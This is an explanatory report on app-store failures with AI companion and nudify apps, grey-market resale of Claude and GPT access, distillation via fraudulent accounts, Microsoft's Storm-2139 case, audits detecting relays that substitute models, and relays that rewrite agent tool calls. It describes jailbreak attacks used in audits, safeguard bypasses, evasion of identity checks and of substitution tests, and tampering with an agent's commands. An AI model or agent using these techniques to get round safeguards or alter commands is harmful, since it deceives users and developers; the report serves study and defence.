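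Talkie got through review without hiding what it was. Apple and Google both listed it as suitable for adults, and a reviewer could have seen that it offered romantic characters. Its age check was weak because users stated their own age, so the 18+ label in the store does little to stop a child who can install the app and type a false birthday.

Unlike FoloToy, which depended on OpenAI's terms and OpenAI's willingness to enforce them, MiniMax ran the app through a subsidiary and could change the characters, the age check and its own models. It could therefore do more to protect children, but owning the app also gave it a commercial reason to keep people talking. Talkie and its Chinese version brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Company documents reportedly showed that users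 of the two apps spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them.

Removing Talkie from the App Store stopped new downloads on iPhones, but installed copies kept working and people could still use it on the web. On 24 November it was still on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

The threat of removal can achieve more than removal. Earlier in 2026, Apple warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app from the store if people could still use it to make sexualised deepfakes. Apple approved an updated version only after xAI added safeguards, IT之家 reports. Such a threat works on a company that wants to stay in the store under its own name, but it would probably have had less effect on the operators of Viefur, who had hundreds of other names.

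### Why the stores' figures do not settle the dispute

Apple says cases like these happen because dishonest developers change their apps after a sound review. Tsai argues that App Review "is not actually capable of defending against bait-and-switch" and can only punish it afterwards.

Apple said it had rejected more than 250,000 apps in 2021 for violating its privacy rules and a million for potentially harmful or unsafe content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Scam App That Led to Hijacked Facebook Ad Accounts* (2022). These figures show that review stops many submissions, but not how many bad apps it misses, such as those that start misbehaving only after approval.

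Counts of removed apps are just as ambiguous, since they rise when more bad apps get in or when the store checks more thoroughly. The 2026 cases at least show who reported the problem.

| Case | Who raised it | Apple's response | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps, early 2026 | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | Removed more than two dozen | Removed more than two dozen |
| Nudify apps in store searches, April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | Removed 15 | Removed seven |
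| Disguised deepfake apps, November | AI Forensics and WIRED | Removed 19 | Removed most before WIRED asked |
| Talkie, November | ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Removed it worldwide | Still listed on 24 November |
| Fake Meta Ads Managers, December | Saleh | Removed 19 | Not applicable |

Outsiders appear in every row partly because these are the cases that reached the news. Google's early removals from the WIRED network suggest that stores also find bad apps on their own, but those cases rarely make the news.

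Studying the apps on sale is more useful than either kind of count. A 2021 study mentioned by MacRumors found that 20 of the App Store's top 1,000 paid apps (2%) were scams. These apps were in the most visible part of the store, so review failures were not extremely rare. But the study is old and covered scams in general, many of which need no hidden switch.

Tsai is right that a check before listing cannot find content the developer has not yet added, and Apple's statement to WIRED supports him. But the stores could still look for such apps after listing them. AI Forensics found the disguised apps by following their adverts, and the Tech Transparency Project found others by typing "undress" into a search box.

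## Resold access to Claude and GPT models, and how developers try to stop it

Apple and Google can remove apps that break their stores' rules, but no store reviews the resellers of access to Claude and GPT models. A reseller collects accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, connects them to a relay and sells access through it, often for about a tenth of the official price. Some customers build their own apps with this access, so people may use a reseller's service without having heard of the reseller.

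### Why people buy from resellers

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that the biggest market appears to be mainland China, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their models. To open an account with Anthropic, a customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Relays accept yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and customers only have to point their software to a different server. China requires AI services to file with the government and pass a security assessment. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that most relays escape punishment, though larger ones face a greater risk.

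Price attracts customers too. AI companies bill API customers by the token, a word or piece of a word. Qian reports that relays usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user describes dozens of relays on the shopping site Taobao charging a fifth to a tenth of official prices. Okta, which makes sign-in software, found English-language services with similar discounts. These services seem to be fewer and smaller than the Chinese ones.

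Buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and companies that route internal work through a relay. Smaller resellers buy wholesale and sell to individuals.

### How the trade works

Few people run every part of the resale business. Qian describes a chain in which account merchants obtain accounts in bulk, other suppliers help them pass sign-up and payment checks, and relay operators sell access through the accounts. Community lists rank the best-known relays by price and reliability.

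The relay software is easy to get. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that most resellers use open-source programs whose legitimate purpose is to spread requests across several API credentials. A reseller loads the program with a pool of accounts and gives each customer a key to the relay. If a developer bans the accounts behind one relay, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

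### Where the discount comes from

One service Okta studied, Poison Claude, charges 5–15% of the official price per token, depending on the model. Its operators say on their website that they pool accounts holding free credits, such as the $100 Amazon gives new cloud customers. Okta confirmed that Amazon was offering this credit in July 2026 and thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups. A page the operators had left open listed 881 users, 872 of them active.

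A second service, Ecomagent, says startup credits explain its prices. Anthropic gives accepted startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credits, and Google offers some AI startups up to $350,000. A sample reply in Ecomagent's documentation contained a code typical of Google's cloud, but none of the replies in Okta's test did. Ecomagent's explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

Resellers also split one subscription among several customers, since a $200 Claude subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API.

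| Source of the discount | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Free cloud credits | Poison Claude's explanation and Amazon's offer | Seller's statement, partly confirmed |
| Startup credits | Ecomagent's explanation | Seller's statement |
| Shared subscriptions, unused quotas, student and corporate discounts | Public discussions that Qian describes | Reported, with no reliable totals |
| Stolen or fraudulent payment cards | Qian, and Lenhard as summarised by Willison | Alleged, share unknown |
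| A cheaper model under the promised name | Researchers' tests of relays | Observed at some relays |
| Sale of customers' conversations | Statements by Chinese developers | Alleged, with no confirmed sales |

The last row matters most for privacy but has the weakest evidence. A relay's logs of a coding assistant's work would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers say that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian acknowledges that nobody has verified systematic sales or identified the buyers. Collections of Claude's outputs with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but they may not have come from relays.

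Qian argues that resellers need income from logs to charge as little as 5 or 10% of the official price. Poison Claude's explanation weakens that argument, because at its prices an account with $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, which is a profit if the account cost less to obtain. A very low price is therefore not evidence that a relay sells conversations, although its operator still could.

The advertised discount can also be misleading. Developers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed for the same account. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses this saving, so its customers use more tokens at the full rate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a large bill comes from account switching or from deliberate padding.

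### What the developers' rules forbid

Developers allow some resale. Cloud companies sell Claude with Anthropic's permission, and OpenRouter resells many models under agreements with their developers. Developers object to resellers they have not authorised and to sales in places they exclude.

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, citing national security and, according to The Hacker News (2026), "legal, regulatory, and security risks". On 5 September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot buy Claude legitimately, even though Anthropic serves Singapore.

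OpenAI does not officially serve mainland China either. As Zhang and colleagues noted, the company warns that reselling its API from unsupported countries can lead to suspension.

These contracts bind whoever opened the account. A programmer who buys from a relay has no contract with the model's developer for that access, and neither do the users of an app built on it. The developer's usage policy may require an app maker to protect children, but only the reseller has accepted that policy.

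### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman says in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company uses a range of detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt relay networks. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Certain uses of Claude, or signs of abuse, can trigger the request. Because the checks are selective, they miss some users. Qian writes that she still uses Claude from mainland China and has not triggered one.

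Okta reports that Anthropic also built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods. A time zone is a crude signal of abuse because Anthropic has many legitimate customers in Asia.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, but they also create a market for other people's identities. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to complete the checks. Traders had earlier sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 on the black market around Worldcoin, an identity project. People who sell their identity may later face the consequences of fraud committed in their name.

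Okta instead recommends making bulk sign-ups harder with passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and API keys that expire quickly. Okta sells this kind of software, but it concedes that passkeys will not stop a determined person from opening an account. Its approach still raises the cost of running thousands of accounts, and it doesn't require face scans.

Enforcement also depends on other companies. Okta reported the services it found to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare, whose network had hidden the location of Poison Claude's server, put a phishing warning on the main site but, as of 16 July 2026, had declined to act against a second web address.

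### The accounts used to copy Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed enforcement report from a model developer. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic says these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

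MiniMax, the owner of Talkie, accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot focused on coding and Claude's use of software tools, while DeepSeek sought examples of reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The totals come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. Many sent variations of the same prompt, and DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns to the three companies through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

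The labs bought access from commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian criticises Anthropic and an April 2026 White House memo for treating relays as a tool that a few labs built to copy models. Anthropic's own description supports her on this point, since the labs were customers in a market that also served others.

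Anthropic describes its evidence but does not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and uses it to argue for US export controls on AI chips. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes critics who call the accusation hypocritical because AI developers train their own models on copyrighted work. These objections are reasons for caution about Anthropic's further claim that the three labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but they don't make the account figures unlikely.

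Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since Claude's coding answers would include few refusals for a copied model to learn from. But Anthropic reports no test of the copied models, and their developers could separately train them to refuse harmful requests.

In response, Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts, is sharing warning signs with other companies and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful to people trying to copy the model. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters most often exploited, and honest users now have to pass those checks too.

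### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group of resellers that it tracks as Storm-2139. In July 2024, it discovered the group using stolen API keys to reach several AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members altered what the services could produce and resold access with instructions for making harmful content. Customers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

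The group had stolen the keys from paying Azure customers and was using up their balances. Closing those customers' accounts would have punished the victims, so Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys and replaced them.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out seven claims.

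| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Defendants accessed its computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | They bypassed controls on its copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | They supplied tools and services for bypassing those controls |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | They made or distributed harmful images whose embedded data named Microsoft as the source |
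| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | They ran a continuing enterprise based on fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | They used its computers without permission and burdened them |
| Tortious interference | They disrupted its contracts with the customers whose keys they used |

Most of these claims concern the stolen access rather than the content of the images. A reseller that opened its own accounts and broke only the rule on resale would have a stronger defence against several of them.

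Microsoft asked for damages, the defendants' profits, a permanent injunction and control of the group's infrastructure. It sought triple damages on the racketeering claim. For circumvention, it asked for either actual damages or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. Collecting such sums from individuals in several countries would be difficult.

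The main known result is the seizure, which Microsoft says disrupted the service and led some members to blame one another. Microsoft (2025) reports in its annual security review that in March 2025 it referred the case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its past operations, includes arrests and prison sentences in other cases. As of July 2026, its entry for this group mentioned only the court order to seize domains.

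The lawsuit also shows that customers can use the same reseller for different purposes. Microsoft alleged that four users had made abusive images, but three others it identified did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

### What pooling does to a ban

Banning an account works best when only one person uses it. When a relay pools accounts, many people can share each one, and one person's requests can pass through many of them.

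Suppose a relay has 900 customers and 100 accounts, and sends each request to an account at random. One customer makes 50 dangerous requests. On average, those requests will pass through about 40 accounts, most of which will carry only one of them. If the developer bans all 40, it disrupts the service for every customer, while the offender can continue through the other 60. If it bans only accounts with more than one dangerous request, it will miss most of the accounts involved.

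The developer also sees the relay's network address instead of the customer's. If OpenAI referred a dangerous request to the police, it could give them only the reseller's details. An end-user identifier would help only if the reseller supplied an accurate one, and a reseller selling anonymity has little reason to do so.

Qian goes further and argues that the relay operator, rather than the developer, controls how the model runs for these users. That is true only if the relay swaps in another model, because the developer's refusals and filters still apply to requests that are forwarded unchanged. Pooling mainly weakens measures that depend on knowing who the user is, such as warnings, age restrictions and bans.

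Comparing accounts can partly make up for this. Anthropic used Clio, a system that looks for patterns across conversations, to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Similar comparisons exposed the distillation campaigns. Both cases involved large numbers of similar requests, whereas one person seeking help with a single dangerous project would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

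### The case against strict blocking

Regional bans exclude many people who pose no particular danger. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. It advises businesses seeking to offer access to American models to reach an agreement with Anthropic. But Anthropic's ownership rule excludes majority Chinese-owned companies, even honest ones.

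A ban can also leave ordinary users with fewer safeguards. A student in Shanghai who uses a relay instead of an official account cannot be sure which company holds their conversations or which model they are paying for. Anthropic is worse off too, because it receives the student's requests without knowing who sent them.

The strongest argument for the ban is national security. Anthropic fears that Chinese AI companies will pass copied capabilities to military and intelligence services. Although individuals can get around the ban, it may still make copying slower and more expensive for a large lab. The February figures show that the labs obtained millions of answers despite the ban, but nobody knows how many they would have obtained without it.

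Lifting the ban would not end resale, because relays would still be much cheaper. A contributor to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* points out that people have little reason to pay full price if a service that charges a tenth as much is easy to use and socially acceptable. Poison Claude's offer is in English, which suggests the discount also attracts buyers outside China.

Developers could reduce resale everywhere by making free credits and flat-rate subscriptions harder to pool. Honest startups might get smaller credits or wait longer for approval, but that is easier to defend on safety grounds than excluding a whole country's researchers. Developers could also offer verified researchers in excluded countries accounts with strict usage limits, if national security rules allowed it. They would then know who was using those accounts and could ban one person without cutting off hundreds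 of others.

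## Whether resold access delivers the model that was paid for

A customer who pays a reseller for a named model can't see directly which model answers. The reseller's relay controls the model name returned with each answer, so the name doesn't prove which model was used. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and maker but not their size or version. A system prompt telling a model it was Meta's LLaMA was usually enough to change its answer. Researchers therefore send the same questions to the relay and to the official API and compare the answers.

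### Resellers in published research

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, published the first systematic audit of shadow APIs in March 2026. To find the services, they looked at papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 papers with public code that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. Searching GitHub for those APIs' addresses led to more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

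Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services later closed. An app maker that depended on one of those four would have lost access to its model and had nobody to hold responsible.

The researchers tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). Their results provide no direct evidence about the other 14 services.

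### Two ways to compare a relay with the official API

The first method, fingerprinting, is a way to estimate which model is behind an endpoint. The program LLMmap sends the endpoint questions chosen because different models answer them differently. It converts the answers into a list of numbers, measures the distance from that list to the stored lists for known models (60 in this audit), and gives the nearest model as its guess.

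Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) were closest to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) were closest to the advertised model, but their distance from it was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

| Kind of mismatch | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 6 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at two services; GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B at another |
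| Older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched a release from March 2025 |
| Larger or newer relative | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5; Gemini-2.0-flash matched Gemini-2.5-flash at two services |

The last row doesn't fit the explanation that the reseller was saving money. The reseller may have served whichever model its accounts could access, or LLMmap may have confused two closely related models.

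It is also unclear whether the two suspect GPT-5 endpoints were running GLM-4-9B. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B would be expected to do far worse. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its database, even if the real one isn't there, and both endpoints were a long way from their match. The safer conclusion is that they did not answer like GPT-5.

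The second method, Model Equality Testing, doesn't try to name the model. It checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the relay and from the official API, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position:

difference = (agreement among relay answers) + (agreement among official answers) − 2 × (agreement between relay and official answers)

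If one model wrote everything, the difference should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups, recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the original, the auditor rejects the claim that the two sources are the same.

The three services failed 40 of 66 such comparisons across four sets of questions. One service failed 19 of its 22, while another failed seven.

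The researchers measured the methods' error rates on six endpoints they built, three genuine and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. The three substitutions copied patterns that the researchers suspected in the market, and each replaced every answer. The methods could do worse against other kinds of substitution.

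### The right model with the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest drop in the audit. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On a legal reasoning test, the resold versions scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

In one MedQA question, a patient in labour with major bleeding asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The correct answer is to treat her and transfer her after a written request. The official API gave this answer in all three runs, while none of the three resellers' versions gave it in any run.

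Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money, which would worsen its answers to hard questions without changing its style. They did not test this explanation. Shortened inputs or other changed settings could also be the cause.

The three services' answers matched the official API's on almost the same share of MedQA questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Three unrelated operators would be unlikely to get such similar figures by making separate changes. Possible explanations include a shared supplier and a shared default setting.

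An app maker who checked only the model's identity would have approved all three endpoints. For a health app, testing the endpoints on medical questions would have been more useful than fingerprinting the model.

### What happened to the refusals

The audit also measured how the resold models responded to harmful requests, which the researchers disguised using four known attacks (GCG, Base64, Combination and FlipAttack). Another model scored each answer, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

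| Model and attack | Test set | Official API | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 at one service |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 at the same service |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 |

The GPT-5-mini scores doubled on one test and rose fivefold on the other, but they stayed close to zero. The Gemini difference is much larger in absolute terms and in the opposite direction, since the resellers' answers were less harmful.

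These results support the claim that safety behaviour is unpredictable through a shadow API, but they do not show that resale always weakens a model's safeguards. The lower Gemini scores also do not show that the resellers made the model safer. Answers score higher when they are usable as well as harmful, so a model that has become worse at medicine and law might score lower because its harmful answers are less competent.

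The uncertainty also affects safety research. A researcher who tests "Gemini" through one of these services could report that the model resists an attack that works well on Google's own API. Readers couldn't notice the error if the researcher didn't name the service.

### Twenty relays in October 2026

Across the 24 endpoints in the CISPA audit, price did not predict the loss of accuracy, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini and delivered something closer to Qwen2.5-7B.

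Wu and colleagues looked at price again in a November 2026 study. They tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the official price, and half charged the official price or more. For each model, they picked 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models got wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would readily explain.

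The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% threshold. Under a stricter count, the figures were seven and one (p = 0.02), but the researchers added this count after the main test missed the threshold and warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

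The flags cover very different problems. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of its answers right, against 100% through the official API. Another cheap relay was flagged because GPT-6 Astra scored 94% there, against 99% through the official API. Of the two flagged relays that charged the official price, one was no longer flagged when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. The other seemed to present the model as part of a coding tool, which could change the model's answers even if the relay hadn't swapped in a different one.

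The sample was not random, and the researchers enlarged it after early results from cheap relays. They required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded many of the Chinese services that dominate the market. The results are a reason to check cheap relays carefully, but not to trust expensive ones without checking.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine combinations were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Several of the five lost flags had rested on small differences that could easily fall above or below the threshold for a flag, and others on larger ones. One relay's deficit on GPT-6 Astra shrank from 24 points to three, while its Claude Opus 5 was still about 25 points below the official version. The researchers did not retest the official API against itself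 in the same way, so it is unclear how many flags would change between tests of a perfectly stable service.

### Forbidden tool calls and extra tokens

Customers pay for more than accuracy. A model can answer with a tool call, a structured request for the customer's software to take an action, such as running a command. Wu and colleagues sent requests that explicitly forbade tool calls, but four relays returned a total of 30 anyway, with 24 coming from one relay.

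The calls were harmless because they named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared, and the researchers did not run any of them. Neither the official APIs nor the relays in the second round returned any such calls. It is unclear whether the relays dropped the instruction not to call tools, failed to translate it or altered the reply. Whatever the cause, an app should reject any tool call it has not allowed, because it cannot count on a relay to pass on the prohibition.

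Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens per request than the researchers had sent. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400 and marked nearly all of them as cached tokens, which cost less.

The researchers could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly what their reported usage implied. One of them was among the relays with large token surpluses. At its listed rates, the input for the 36-token question should have cost about 0.005 cents, but the extra tokens raised that to about 0.09 cents, or 17 times as much. Both sums are tiny, but the difference would add up for an app that sends millions of short messages, and customers could not predict it by comparing listed prices.

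Either a hidden system prompt of about 4,200 tokens or false accounting would explain the surplus. A hidden prompt would matter more to users because several pages of someone else's instructions could weaken the app maker's own, such as an instruction to be careful with children. All five relays with large surpluses were also flagged for accuracy in both rounds, though this doesn't show that any hidden text caused the errors.

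### Replacing only some of the answers

One relay that charged the official price passed the first round but fell 25 points behind on GPT-6 Astra in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, or that Super Bowl LX had not yet taken place, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. A customer would see this pattern if the relay were sending part of its traffic to an older model.

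Researchers call it partial substitution when a relay sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Sending one request in ten to the cheaper model saves less than sending all of them, but it is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the copy supplied a fifth of the answers, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that made no substitutions.

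Wu and colleagues checked their own method by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models in 1,000 simulations for each combination.

| Model on sale | Cheaper substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% caught | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | Over 99% | 100% |
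| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. Even so, a relay could have replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna and almost always passed. Some of the 11 relays that weren't flagged in the first round may therefore substitute part of the time.

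Several newer tests aim at this problem. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits, so some replies are very unlikely to come from the model on sale. Suppose a substitute gives such a telltale reply with probability q, and the relay sends a share s of requests to it. The chance of seeing at least one telltale reply in n requests is:

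1 − (1 − s × q)ⁿ

If the relay replaces 10% of answers and half of the substitute's replies are ones the genuine model almost never gives, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching it with 60 requests. If the relay replaces only 5%, the auditor needs about 120. When the two models tend to give similar replies, the auditor can only look for a slight shift in the overall pattern, and halving the share of replaced answers roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

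In a trial with 17 commercial and open models, a test using 80 requests checked whether a relay was replacing some of a model's answers with another model's. When 30% of answers were replaced, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the replaced share to within about four percentage points. These results cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 were too difficult to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related.

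Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a similar idea. They ask a model five questions, 50 times each, and every question has it pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. A standard statistical test compares the relay's choices with a stored record from the official API. The method reliably distinguished 16 models, including recent Claude and GPT models, when the relay replaced every answer. A check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced. The estimates of partial substitution come only from simulations, and for some models a small change in settings caused a false alarm.

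*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms that arise when an honest service chooses its own randomness and other settings. These choices can shift all of the service's answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers alone and makes a few of them odd. The auditor runs the promised model on a separate computer and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. The auditor then finds the single randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, which removes the general shift, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations from what the model would normally write. If there are more of these than honest settings would produce, the auditor flags the service.

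In audits of 200 requests, API-TAIL raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time at each of 26 endpoints that served the promised model. When another model supplied one answer in ten, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. On long answers, it almost never detected one version of the promised model's predecessor, even when that version supplied a quarter of them. The test requires running a copy of the promised model, so it works for open models such as Qwen and Gemma but not for GPT or Claude, whose developers keep them private.

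All these tests can fail against a relay that detects them. A request for a random digit, repeated 50 times, looks nothing like ordinary traffic, so the relay could send it to the genuine model. A relay could also start a conversation with the genuine model and switch to a substitute later. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that a substitute model can pick up the original's identity from earlier messages in a chat. Tests that ask each question in a new conversation would miss such a switch, which could matter most in companion apps, where conversations are long.

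### How far to trust a failed check

To estimate how likely it is that a flagged relay is cheating, an app maker needs to know both the test's error rates and how common cheating is among the relays being tested.

In the controlled trial, LLMmap had a 3% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. If one endpoint in five served a different model from the one sold, then in a sample of 1,000, a test with these error rates would correctly flag 190 of the 200 substituted endpoints and wrongly flag 24 of the 800 genuine ones. A failed check would therefore be right about 89% of the time (190 of 214).

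| Share of endpoints that are dishonest | Chance that a failed check is right | Chance that an endpoint that passes is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 20 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 4.9% |

How likely a failed check is to be a false alarm depends on how common cheating is. If cheating is rare among large relays that disclose their routes, most failed checks there will be false alarms. In the CISPA audit, nearly half the endpoints failed, and a 3% false-alarm rate would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures. Most of those failures are probably real differences, if the error rates measured on six laboratory endpoints also apply to endpoints on the market.

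Repeating the test helps if its errors are random. If only one endpoint in 100 substitutes another model, a second failed test raises the probability of substitution from 24% to 91%. But a relay that serves the right model and fails because of unusual settings will fail again, so a second test adds little. The last column of the table also doesn't apply to partial substitution, which LLMmap's controlled trial did not include. A pass is much weaker evidence that a relay isn't replacing one answer in ten.

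Most of these checks also need answers from the official API, which customers usually can't get in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Independent testing sites could run the checks for them, and some resellers already display "model verification passed" badges. Wu and colleagues found that the public descriptions of the monitoring sites they reviewed did not include the error rates needed to interpret a score. A badge also gives the result only for the day of the test, and relays in their study changed within three weeks.

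Zhang and colleagues recommend buying from the official API wherever possible. For those who can't, they suggest testing a relay before use, repeating small tests every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers. Proving which model wrote a particular answer would require the companies involved to cooperate, for example by providing hardware proofs or signed responses.

People who use an app built on a relay are even less able to check which model they get, because the app's system prompt and filters would interfere with test questions. They depend on the app maker to check, and an app maker that chose a relay for its low price may not want to pay for answers from the official service for comparison.

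## Relays that rewrite what an AI agent is told to do

A relay can send every request to the promised model and still change the reply on its way back. In a chat app, the user reads the altered reply and may doubt it. An agent, which is software that lets a model carry out a task step by step, often acts on the reply before anyone has read it.

A relay can rewrite an agent's instructions without breaking any encryption, because it already decrypts everything it passes on. Stricter certificate checks would only confirm that the agent had reached the relay whose address the customer entered. That relay may also forward requests to another one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a Taobao reseller who buys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. Every company in that chain can read and change the conversation, but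 the customer knows only the first.

### Why agents are more exposed than chat apps

A coding agent sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as one for running commands. The model replies with an explanation and a tool call. The agent's software runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. Only the tool call determines what the computer does, so a relay can change the command without changing the explanation. The altered call still has the right format, and it runs with whatever permissions the programmer gave the agent.

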